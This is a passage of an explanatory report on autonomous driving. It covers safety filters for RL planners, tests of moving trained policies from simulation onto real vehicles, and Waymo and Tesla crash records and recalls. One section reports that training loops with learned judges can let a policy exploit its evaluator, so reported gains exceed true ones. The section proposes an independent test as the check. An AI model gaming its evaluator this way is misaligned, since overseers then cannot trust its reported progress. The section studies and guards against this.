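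Some of the largest reductions in collisions come from tests with weak policies. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained RL policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in four scenarios without the filter, and none with it. Each run lasted 30 seconds, so the counts probably include repeated contacts. The test shows that a filter can prevent collisions by a poorly trained policy, but it did not measure how much a filter would help a good planner.

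A shield can also hinder progress. Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, trained policies to join a platoon, a line of automated vehicles driving close together, on a simulated motorway shared with human-driven cars. A PPO policy whose reward penalised risky behaviour joined in about 98% of attempts and collided in fewer than 1%, although it needed more steps than the other policies. A separate safety controller also prevented collisions effectively, but its interventions could make joining less efficient.

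A separate check can reduce a learned planner's collisions and also let the car drive further. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that checks and adjusts the plans of VAD, an end-to-end planner. Over 220 routes, the layer cut collisions from 117 to 97 and raised the average share of the route completed by 15.8 percentage points. Because the car drove further, collisions per kilometre fell by more, from 8.19 to 5.62. In a smaller test on 36 routes, removing the check for overlaps with other road users raised collisions from 10 to 17 with almost no change in the distance driven, so the check was preventing crashes without making the car drive less. But a car that still collides more than five times per kilometre is far from safe, so the layer could not make up for a poor planner.

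### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo runs a checker on its driving model on public roads. According to Waymo's August 2026 account, the checker tests every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It is "AI-based" and uses reinforcement learning and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI.

Unlike RSS, a trained checker may be able to judge situations for which nobody has written a rule. But engineers can't prove that it is right in the way they can prove that a following distance is safe, and, like a trained planner, it may fail in unfamiliar situations.

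Waymo calls the layer independent, but its December 2025 description of the driving model lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the model's outputs, alongside the paths. If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the model could affect both the path and the check. Waymo doesn't publish how often the layer blocks a path or how often the layer is wrong, so outsiders can't work out how much of the company's safety record is due to the layer.

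### Errors that the planner and the checker share

The RSS formula assumes that the positions and speeds it receives for other road users are correct. If the woman behind the van is missing from the object list, a checker that reads the same list can't calculate the gap to her, and it approves the path. In the Tempe crash, a checker using the software's own list would often have read the pedestrian as a stationary object.

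The obvious remedy is to give the checker its own sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using three recognition systems built on different technologies and treating a situation as dangerous when at least two of them classify it that way. Braking whenever any one system raised an alarm would miss fewer dangers, but each system sometimes detects objects that aren't there, and braking hard for one of these at high speed can cause a rear-end crash.

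If each system misses a danger with probability *p* and raises a false alarm with probability *p*, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6*cp*². As in the 2016 argument for separate modules, *c* limits how strongly the errors are correlated. With *p* at one in 100,000 per hour and *c* = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target of one dangerous error in a billion hours. But if each system also misses 1% of the dangers that any other system misses, the chance that the vote misses a danger could reach 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 300 times the target. Fog or an overturned lorry could plausibly cause that much overlap.

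*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports a test of independent detection in simulation. The system compares camera and lidar readings to make its own list of objects, and uses a vision-language model to judge which ones matter. Fixed rules then use this list to score each proposed path on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. On Fail2Drive, a set of unfamiliar situations in CARLA, the checker improved the driving scores of all three planners tested, and collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. Separate software can detect a pedestrian that the planner's own network missed, but not one hidden from every sensor, such as behind a van.

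### Assumptions about other road users

A safety check needs some assumption about people the car can't see. Under RSS, a car may drive as if a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't suddenly cut into its path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the worst-case assumption, that every hidden spot contains someone moving at any possible speed, because cars could then hardly move.

In the street example, a checker that makes this assumption would let the car pass the van at 10 metres a second, and the car would hit the woman at about 5.5 metres a second. The formal rule caps the assumed speed of hidden road users. If the cap is above her walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, the car has to allow for her, but it must also slow for many vans with nobody behind them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set such values. The checker can enforce the chosen values consistently,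 but it can't determine what risk is acceptable.

The braking assumptions can also be wrong. With the two cars travelling at 20 m/s, 40.4 metres apart, the rear car can hit the front car at 6.3 m/s if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s². If the front car brakes as assumed but a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the rear car hits it at 10.5 m/s.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports that collisions occurred when the vehicle changed but the shield was not updated, mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Updating the shield's braking model eliminated all the collisions, but the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. A carmaker would therefore have to keep the model accurate as brakes wear and loads change.

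Another response is to make the filter stricter when conditions look unfamiliar. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) does this by leaving more margin as confidence falls. The mathematical guarantee still applies only within the conditions the filter was designed for, and outside them the filter's estimate of the danger can be wrong.

### When braking is the wrong response

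A checker whose only fallback is braking can stop a car in a motorway lane or in the middle of a junction, where other traffic may hit it. In some of the cases where *AutoAgent0* avoided a collision, the car ended up stationary because the system had found no acceptable way forward.

*AutoAgent0* has more options than most systems when its rules reject all of the planner's paths. A vision-language model then chooses a manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, going round an obstacle or reversing. If the rules reject that too, the model adjusts it or picks another. The car still gets stuck when no manoeuvre in its library fits the situation.

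RSS also requires a car to swerve if it can avoid one crash without causing another. According to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page, this duty outranks rules about lane lines and shoulders. A checker that treated every traffic law as absolute would block a swerve across a lane line or onto a shoulder, so its designers have to rank the rules.

Checkers can also intervene earlier and more gently. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares a shield with automatic emergency braking in simulated parking among pedestrians. In one example, the shield avoided the collision by slowing sooner and braking less hard. A shield can also reduce collisions without keeping larger gaps. The adaptive shield in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) often allowed smaller gaps than the unshielded policy left, and still cut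 collisions sharply.

Sharing information between the planner and the checker can also help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a safety layer that uses the learned system's estimate of the lane to recognize when some obstacles are outside the car's lane. As a result, it often eased off the throttle where it would otherwise have made an emergency stop. The safety layer also sent warnings to the planner. In nuPlan, the car finished 29 of 39 runs because the planner could change its path in time. In CARLA, every run ended early because the planner reacted too late or not at all. Sharing the lane estimate makes the planner and safety layer less independent, since a wrong estimate can cause errors in both, so the design restricts when the safety layer may use it.

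## Do gains in simulation carry over to real vehicles?

Only a few groups have published tests in which an RL-trained policy controlled a real vehicle, and most of those tests were short and slow. In the most carefully controlled test, from November 2026, a policy that RL had improved in simulation also drove further on a real road than the previous version, but neither version made it around the first bend. Researchers call the loss of performance between simulator and road the sim-to-real gap.

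### Early road tests

Training on the car itself avoids the gap between simulation and reality. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at Wayve let a small electric car learn to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The car started with a random network, used one front camera, and was rewarded for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. It learned the task in 11 to 35 attempts, depending on how the network processed the image. Trial and error was safe here because a car drifts out of its lane slowly enough for a person to correct it. The method would be poorly suited to learning about pedestrians who step out from behind vans, since they appear rarely and leave the safety driver about a second to react.

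In *Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Autonomous Driving* (2019), Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues trained a driving policy in the CARLA simulator and then used it to control a full-size car. The policy's network received both the camera image and a segmentation of it, so that it relied less on how simulated roads look. The group reported that the policy transferred to real roads.

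The largest trial by number of vehicles took place in November 2022, when the CIRCLES research consortium ran 100 cars with RL-trained controllers in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The controllers were trained to improve traffic flow by damping the stop-and-go waves that form in dense traffic. They set only each car's speed, while a human driver steered. The trial shows that an RL policy trained in simulation can run on many cars at once, but it is not evidence about full driving, which also involves junctions, lane choices and pedestrians.

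### A policy from CARLA on a real van

On 23 December 2025, an electric Ford van drove itself through three short scenarios on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin. For *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had trained its policies entirely in the CARLA simulator with SAC, an actor-critic method that also rewards varied actions. Each policy drove using one front camera. A safety layer capped the van's speed at 15 km/h, and a safety driver could take over at any time.

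The group tested two policies that differed only in their reward. A vision-language model helped compute both rewards during training but did not help control the van. The simpler reward compares a single simulated image with descriptions such as "clear road" and "collision". The other also has a larger model assess several frames whenever a hazard is near.

| Scenario | Successes, richer reward | Successes, simpler reward |
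|---|---|---|
| Following a car whose speed varies | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 |
| Going round a parked vehicle and cones | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5 of 20 |
| Stop sign, with a pedestrian near the crossing in some trials | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2 of 20 |

A trial counted as a success if the van finished in time without the safety driver stepping in. At the stop sign, the driver had to take over in 4 trials with the richer reward and in 16 with the simpler one.

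Huang and colleagues describe the trials as a proof of concept, with one van at one site on one day. Even if the trials were independent, 15 successes in 20 would be consistent with a true success rate from about 51% to 91%.

The same transferred policy did much worse in CARLA, where it completed 8 of 30 runs, collided in 9 and ran a red light in 13. It looked better on the road because the road tests were easier, with isolated hazards, low speeds and no dense traffic or signals. The two policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the road, but the gap between them was much smaller in simulation. The policy with the simpler reward completed 6 of the 30 simulated runs, only two fewer than the other, but failed 18 of 20 trials at the real stop sign.

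Another of the group's checks is harder to reconcile with the good results. Before the trials, the group replayed recorded camera frames through the policy with the richer reward. The policy's average target speed was 30.0 km/h when the frames showed a hazard at the stop sign and 32.4 km/h when the road was clear. The replay only approximates real driving, but a target of 30 km/h near a pedestrian doesn't suggest that the car is about to stop. Some of the stopping may have come from the safety layer.

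### Causes of the gap and remedies

Huang and colleagues used CARLA to measure how much a policy's success rate fell with each step towards a real vehicle. The original policy received an exact overhead map from the simulator, controlled the steering and throttle directly, and succeeded in 57% of runs. When it had to give its commands as physical quantities that any vehicle can follow, the rate fell to 37%. When a map computed from the camera replaced the exact one, the rate fell to 27%, even after further training. The original policy succeeded in 20% of runs when given the camera-based map without any adaptation. The samples are small, but the results suggest that vehicle dynamics and perception errors each reduce the success rate considerably.

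The dynamics matter because the same steering command turns different vehicles by different amounts. In the simplest model, a vehicle with wheelbase *L* follows a curve of curvature κ (one divided by the radius) when its front wheels turn by

$$\delta=\arctan(L\kappa)$$

The Madison policy outputs a curvature and a target speed, which separate software converts for the van, because the front-wheel angle needed for a given bend depends on the wheelbase. On a bend with a 20-metre radius, a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase needs an angle of about 8.3 degrees, while the van, with a wheelbase of 3.67 metres, needs about 10.4 degrees. At the car's angle, the van would follow a radius of about 25 metres and run wide. Calibrating the van took about 30 minutes, including ten minutes of driving on a straight road to tune the speed controller.

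Measurement can't remove every difference, so many groups also randomise the simulated vehicle. In the Tartu simulator, Sisask and colleagues gave each car a friction coefficient μ between 0.7 and 1.3 and capped its acceleration at μ times gravity. The maximum speed on the 20-metre bend therefore ranges from 11.7 to 16.0 metres a second, depending on grip. They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1, so a command for 10 degrees of steering might produce 9 or 11. A policy trained this way has to learn to correct the car when it drifts wide.

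Without these hidden factors, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. CARLA is also a simulator, so this is only indirect evidence about real cars. Randomisation also helps only within the range it covers. The Tartu policies were never trained on surfaces as slippery as ice, where μ can be about 0.1, which would limit the car to about 4.4 metres a second on the same bend.

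Policies that learn from rendered images must cope with real scenes that look different, so training usually varies colours, textures and lighting. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied images more selectively. Their method breaks an image into wave patterns, whose strength carries much of the lighting and texture and whose alignment carries much of the shape. It changes the strength, keeps the alignment, and protects the parts of the image that most influenced an earlier policy's steering. The resulting policy drove further than one trained with random changes, especially on unfamiliar maps with cluttered backgrounds. The vehicles were small Duckietown robots on model roads, so the result may not hold for cars.

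The Madison policy mostly avoided this problem because a pre-trained network first labelled the road and other objects in the camera image. But this labelling introduced errors. On 200 CARLA frames, the computed overhead map marked 51.1% of its area as road, but the correct figure was 31.1%. For vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and traffic lights, the computed and exact maps overlapped by less than 1%, because the software placed objects only roughly. The policy could adapt because it had trained on such maps and their errors were consistent from frame to frame.

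Xiaomi likewise trained the road version of DriveRL partly on its cars' own perception output and, according to *DriveZero*, also randomised the simulation extensively.

The behaviour of other drivers is harder to randomise realistically, because it depends on what the car does. Xiaomi used self-play for the road version of DriveRL to make the simulated traffic respond more naturally, although self-play had brought no consistent gain on nuPlan. Xiaomi reports no road measurement that shows whether self-play helped, or whether it taught the "alien" conventions that Cornelisse and colleagues warned about.

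### Road tests by companies

Xiaomi has run DriveRL on a small fleet in real traffic. Its inputs came from the cars' object detection, mapping and navigation software, so the test covered the planner that works from object lists, not the camera-only DriveZero system. The September 2026 report includes a demonstration video from a crowded urban road, but gives no distance, speed, number of interventions or comparison with another planner. This shows that the planner can run on a real car, but not how well it drives.

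NVIDIA has also published little evidence on whether such gains carry over to real vehicles. Its vision-language-action model, which writes a short explanation before it outputs a path, learned first by imitation and then by RL. The RL rewards covered the quality of the explanation, whether the path matched it, and safe, smooth driving. On recorded scenes, RL with all of these rewards lowered the share of paths with a close encounter from 6.9% to 3.7%. NVIDIA then tested the model on city streets and reported that it handled complex situations without human intervention, producing a plan in 99 milliseconds. The company didn't report the distance driven or compare the model with its version before RL, so the road test doesn't show what RL added.

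Waymo also uses RL in training, and the next section covers its crash record.

*EponaX* (2026), by the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, gives much more detail about its road tests. It reports that RL raised the NAVSIM score from 91.9 to 92.5, but it doesn't describe using RL for the road model, so the road results are useful mainly as a comparison. The road model learned from about 35,000 hours of recorded driving. It drove about 240 km on four urban routes in Shanghai, by day and night and partly in rain, with a safety driver.

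The driver intervened 64 times, about 27 times per 100 km. Horizon Robotics classes 12 of these interventions as safety-related, about 5 per 100 km. Most of the others concerned traffic lights or following the route. The driver intervened at 24 of 570 traffic lights. Failing to stop at a red light would also be dangerous, so 12 may be too low.

The team also tested variants of the model, each for one lap of about 20 km, and compared the results with their benchmark scores:

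| Variant | NAVSIM score | Score on the hard NAVSIM v2 set | Interventions in one lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current action not in the input | 90.2 | 40.8 | 8 |
| Current action in the input | 90.7 | 39.1 | 63 |
| Planner uses all 28 layers of the main network | 90.3 | 40.3 | 9 |
| Planner uses only the last layer | 90.2 | 39.8 | 76 |

The variant that received its own current action scored slightly higher on the main benchmark, but on the road it tended to continue whatever it was doing. It moved off properly at 13.3% of opportunities, such as when a light turned green, against 91.5% for the other variant. An open-loop test hides this habit of repeating the last action.

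Each variant drove only one lap, and traffic differed between laps, but chance is unlikely to explain 8 interventions against 63, or 9 against 76. The variants scored almost the same on the benchmark, yet a safety driver could tell them apart within minutes. A half-point difference on NAVSIM is therefore weak evidence that one planner is better on the road, and many published improvements are about that size.

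### How a training loop can misjudge its own progress

A gain in simulation may not be real, even before the policy reaches the road. Many groups now improve policies in a loop. In each round the policy drives, an evaluator scores the result, the policy trains on what scored well, and the new version replaces the old one if its score is higher. The evaluator may be a network that learned to predict driving scores. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), the Wisconsin group that ran the Madison trials, studied in *Keep or Roll Back?* what happens when this evaluator also decides which version to keep. They surveyed 56 such loops in driving and robotics and found none with both reported results for every round and a measured case of the policy exploiting its evaluator.

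They divide a false gain into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{reported}-\text{unseen}}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{(\text{reported}-\text{own})}_{\text{judge error}}+\underbrace{(\text{own}-\text{unseen})}_{\text{transfer gap}}$$

Here "reported" is the gain according to the loop's judge, "own" is the true gain on the loop's own test data, and "unseen" is the true gain on data the loop has never used. Suppose the reported gain is 6 points, but the true gain is 2 on the same scenes and −3 on scenes from another city. The judge error is then 6 − 2 = 4 points, and the transfer gap is 2 − (−3) = 5 points. Even with a perfect judge, the loop would have kept the new policy, which is worse in the other city, because it did improve by 2 points on the loop's own scenes.

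In one driving experiment, a policy trained on scenes from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In each round it proposed 20 paths per scene, a learned judge picked one, and the policy trained on those picks. An independent judge then calculated the exact NAVSIM score on 16,685 frames from Boston that were kept out of training. The policy learns by copying its best-rated outputs, which is not strictly RL, but RL also pushes a policy towards whatever its judge rates highly.

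In 10 of 45 rounds, the loop reported a gain but the independent judge measured a loss. When the learned judge made the decisions, it kept three new policies, all of which were worse in Boston. These mistakes came in runs where the judge had been retraining on its own preferences. In the first round of those runs, the reported gain exceeded the Boston gain by 9.5 points, 7.0 of which came from judge error. The judge was already unreliable outside its training cities before the first round, when it wrongly approved 38% of the worst paths in Boston, compared with 16% on the loop's own scenes.

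The transfer gap was large even with exact scoring. In separate runs that started from a published, fully trained model, the new policies gained 4.7 to 5.8 points on the loop's own test scenes and lost 7.5 to 10.7 in Boston. An exact judge restricted to the loop's own scenes would have kept 8 of these 15 policies. About 70% of the drop also appeared on other recordings from the training cities, so overfitting to particular drives caused most of it and the change of city caused only some.

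In one round of a test on simulated robot arms, a network used to judge success wrongly approved 65 of 196 failures. In the examples the group shows, the gripper was still holding a can at the edge of the basket, and the final image differed from a success by a few pixels.

Huang and colleagues propose using the independent judge to test whether a new policy is better than the old one. It compares the two policies on one recorded drive after another and calculates a range for the true gain after each. The range allows for repeated checking, so the testers can stop as soon as the result is clear. They keep the new policy only if the whole range is above zero, and otherwise go back to the old one. On 76 pairs of policies with known true differences, this test accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses.

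A learned judge can also reject real improvements. In another loop, the policy trained on new recordings of expert driving and improved. The independent test accepted all 11 first improvements over the starting policy, but the learned judge accepted only one. The policy's score in Boston rose from 63.8 to 67.4 under the independent test and to 64.9 under the learned judge.

### A blind comparison on the road

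The Boston scores still come from simulation, so the group then ran an independent test on a real road. They used ReCogDrive, a published camera-based planner trained first by imitation and then by RL, with the NAVSIM score as the RL reward. It scored 86.1 on 12,118 NAVSIM scenes before RL and 90.4 after. The road test was meant to show whether that 4.3-point gain would carry over to a real vehicle.

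Both versions drove the same electric van through the same software in November 2026, in daylight on a dry road. Neither had trained on data from the van. Each produced a new plan from the front camera every 0.8 seconds. The speed limit was 4 metres a second. The main route was 144 metres long, with 25 metres of straight road before a left bend of about 55 degrees. In each pair of drives, the two versions drove one straight after the other in random order, under labels that didn't reveal which was which. A drive ended when the safety driver braked or steered, or when the van got stuck.

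| Pair | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 m | 55 m |
| 2 | 30 m | 57 m |
| 3 | 39 m | 49 m |
| 4 | 45 m | 47 m |
| 5 | 45 m | 48 m |
| 6 | 44 m | 54 m |
| Average | 41.2 m | 51.6 m |

The RL-trained version went further in all six pairs of drives, which would happen by chance once in 64 times if the versions were equally good. But neither version finished the route, because the safety driver stopped all 12 drives in the first half of the bend, where the planned paths headed for the inner kerb. Both versions completed all their drives on a straight 60-metre route. On a right-hand bend, where the group ran only one pair of drives, the RL version reached 98 metres and the other version reached 83.

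The result fits the simulator's more detailed scores. Much of the NAVSIM gain came from staying on the road. In 440 scenes only the older version left the drivable area, and in 72 only the RL version did. Collisions hardly changed. On the van, the RL version similarly stayed on course for longer in the bend, though it improved from a very poor starting point. The routes had no obstacles, so the test could not measure collisions.

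After six pairs, the size of the gain was still uncertain, and the group's range for it ran from a loss of 50% of the route to a gain of 57%. Their test also requires at least ten pairs before it can accept a new version, so it could not have accepted one after six.

The measure also depends on when the safety driver chose to intervene. After each drive, the driver guessed which version had been in control, and was right in only 2 of 12 cases on the main route. Random guessing would give about six correct answers, so the driver may have noticed a difference between the versions but mixed up which was which.

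The group also had three vision-language models judge the driving videos, and they did far worse than the safety driver. All three rated the straight drives, which the van had completed, as more likely to need an intervention than most of the drives on the bends.

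## What do crash records show, and how much driving would be enough?

Measuring a crash rate takes millions of miles, so road tests as short as ReCogDrive's can't measure safety, and the evidence has to come from commercial fleets. Companies in the United States must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but no federal rule requires them to report how far the vehicles drove. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports in its summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't work out how often their cars crash.

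### Which crashes count

A fair comparison of driverless cars and human drivers has to count the same kinds of crash for both. Until June 2025, NHTSA required driverless-car companies to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above about $1,000, and around half of their crashes are never reported to the police.

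Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this by reading the companies' descriptions of each incident. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped another 241 because the incident happened off public roads, wasn't really a crash, involved a human driving, or had no usable description. For each of the other 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They counted "maybe" as yes. This left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

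Those cars had driven about 50 million miles (80 million km), so Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes. In another seven, the severity of any injury was unknown. If people were hurt in all seven, Waymo's rate would still be about 72% lower.

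The result depends on leaving out minor incidents. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate. The researchers excluded 308 of these 372. Waymo would match the human rate only if 139 of those exclusions (45%) were wrong, which seems unlikely because the reports mention police involvement in only 16% of all the excluded incidents. If the researchers had counted only the definite cases and no "maybes", Waymo's rate would have been 0.50 per million miles.

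| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo's rate is similar in the three larger samples, so most of the variation comes from the human rates. The human rate in Phoenix is nearly twice the rate in San Francisco, partly because Arizona drivers must report damage above $300. The San Francisco human rate also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. If city streets are riskier than the region as a whole, the 35% understates Waymo's advantage there.

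The Austin data are too few to show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers. At the human rate, a fleet driving 555,000 miles would be expected to have 1.9 crashes, and Waymo had two. The data are consistent with a true Waymo rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

Waymo's advantage also depends on the type of crash. Its cars drove into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles drove into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, 40% below the human rate, but the confidence interval just includes no difference. The rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly above the human one, but the study includes only three, too few to show whether Waymo's cars are safer around cyclists.

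### Waymo's own figures and the objections to them

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers on the same kinds of street, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction represents about three crashes, where 58 would be expected at the human rate.

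The improvement again varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%, from an expected 93 to 7.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in a crash much like the example of the woman behind the van. According to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. The crash figures include this as one injury crash, but they can't show whether the car should have been going more slowly past double-parked vehicles at school drop-off time, which is the question that matters most for a planner.

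The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the estimate of the human crash rate. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo raises the police figures because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes, and it gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Adjusting for unreported crashes alone would raise 1.27 only to about 1.87. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below its benchmark and would be 64% below 1.87, though the second comparison is rough because the periods and definitions differ.

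Critics also object to the benchmark for Waymo's cars. The human crash figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they show how people drive on average, not how well an alert person can drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either average or alert drivers, and add that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way.

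About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the others. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the drop in injury crashes.

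Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures cover only those streets, so they can't show how safe the cars would be elsewhere. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because it has too few miles on them.

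### Dangerous behaviour without a crash

A car can break an important rule many times before it hits anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off while the bus's stop arm was still out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software Waymo released in August 2025, which used a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars already had a planning feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new method made this feature dangerous, because the system sometimes determined that the car was blocking the school bus and should drive on. Engineers who tested the new method only on forecast accuracy might well have missed this.

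Waymo updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company about a letter listing 19 cases of its cars illegally passing school buses in Austin.

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after the update was complete.

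Waymo's cars have also had trouble with floods. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 driving systems that could slow down for standing water on higher-speed roads and then drive into it. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. An empty car still got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*. Waymo then suspended service in six southern cities, including Atlanta, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

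In the same month, Waymo stopped driving on freeways because several cars had entered sections closed for construction. It resumed in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. In another case, a car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

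California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew them from freeways everywhere. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once for the closed lanes and once because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. It had fixed the hand-signal fault but had no fix for the closed-lane fault.

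Waymo reports no collisions in the closed lanes or the recalled school-bus cases, so these incidents leave its crash rate unchanged. A fleet can crash much less often than people do and still be worse than most people at recognising a flooded road or a closed lane, because these situations are rare.

### Why Tesla's figures don't compare

Much of the public evidence on Tesla comes from NHTSA's defect investigations. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with its Full Self-Driving software, then called a beta, because the software could break traffic laws at intersections, for instance by not stopping fully at stop signs. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. A year later, it opened another investigation into about 2.9 million cars after reports that the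 software ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes. NHTSA had 58 such reports at the time, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

These numbers can't be turned into a crash rate. Fourteen crashes could be many or few, depending on how far the cars had driven with the software on and how many crashes nobody reported. The reports also differ from Waymo's because they cover Level 2 cars, whose drivers catch many of the software's mistakes. But a driver who trusts the system too much may react late to a mistake that an alert driver would have caught.

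Tesla's robotaxis are closer in purpose to Waymo's cars. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a company employee in the front passenger seat, so its first miles were not driverless in Waymo's sense. Tesla reports the crashes to NHTSA but has withheld the written descriptions as confidential. The IIHS method uses those descriptions to separate minor crashes from serious ones, and it also requires the mileage. Without both, nobody outside Tesla can make the comparison that Teoh and colleagues made for Waymo.

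### What a crash rate can't attribute

Even Waymo's crash record gives little evidence about RL. Waymo trains its driving model with imitation and RL, and the cars also depend on lidar, radar, cameras, detailed maps, an onboard checker and staff who answer questions remotely. A low crash rate results from all of these and from Waymo's choice of streets and weather.

A school-bus incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how hard it is to assign responsibility. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker mistakenly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. In other cases, a remote worker's correct answer may have prevented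 an error, but crash records don't show how often that happens.

Waymo could in principle measure what RL adds by running two versions that differ only in their RL training. Crashes are too rare for this to be quick. Suppose the version without the extra training has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's current rate, and RL cuts that by 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version would have to drive

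$$m=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.67+0.536)}{(0.67-0.536)^2}\approx 527\ \text{million miles}$$

Each version would have to drive that far, which is almost twice Waymo's whole driverless record. If RL halved the crash rate, about 70 million miles per version would be enough. The same arithmetic applies to comparing a modular system with an end-to-end one. No company has published such a comparison, so we can't tell from public records how much of any fleet's safety comes from RL or from a particular division of recognition, prediction and planning.

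### How many miles without a death

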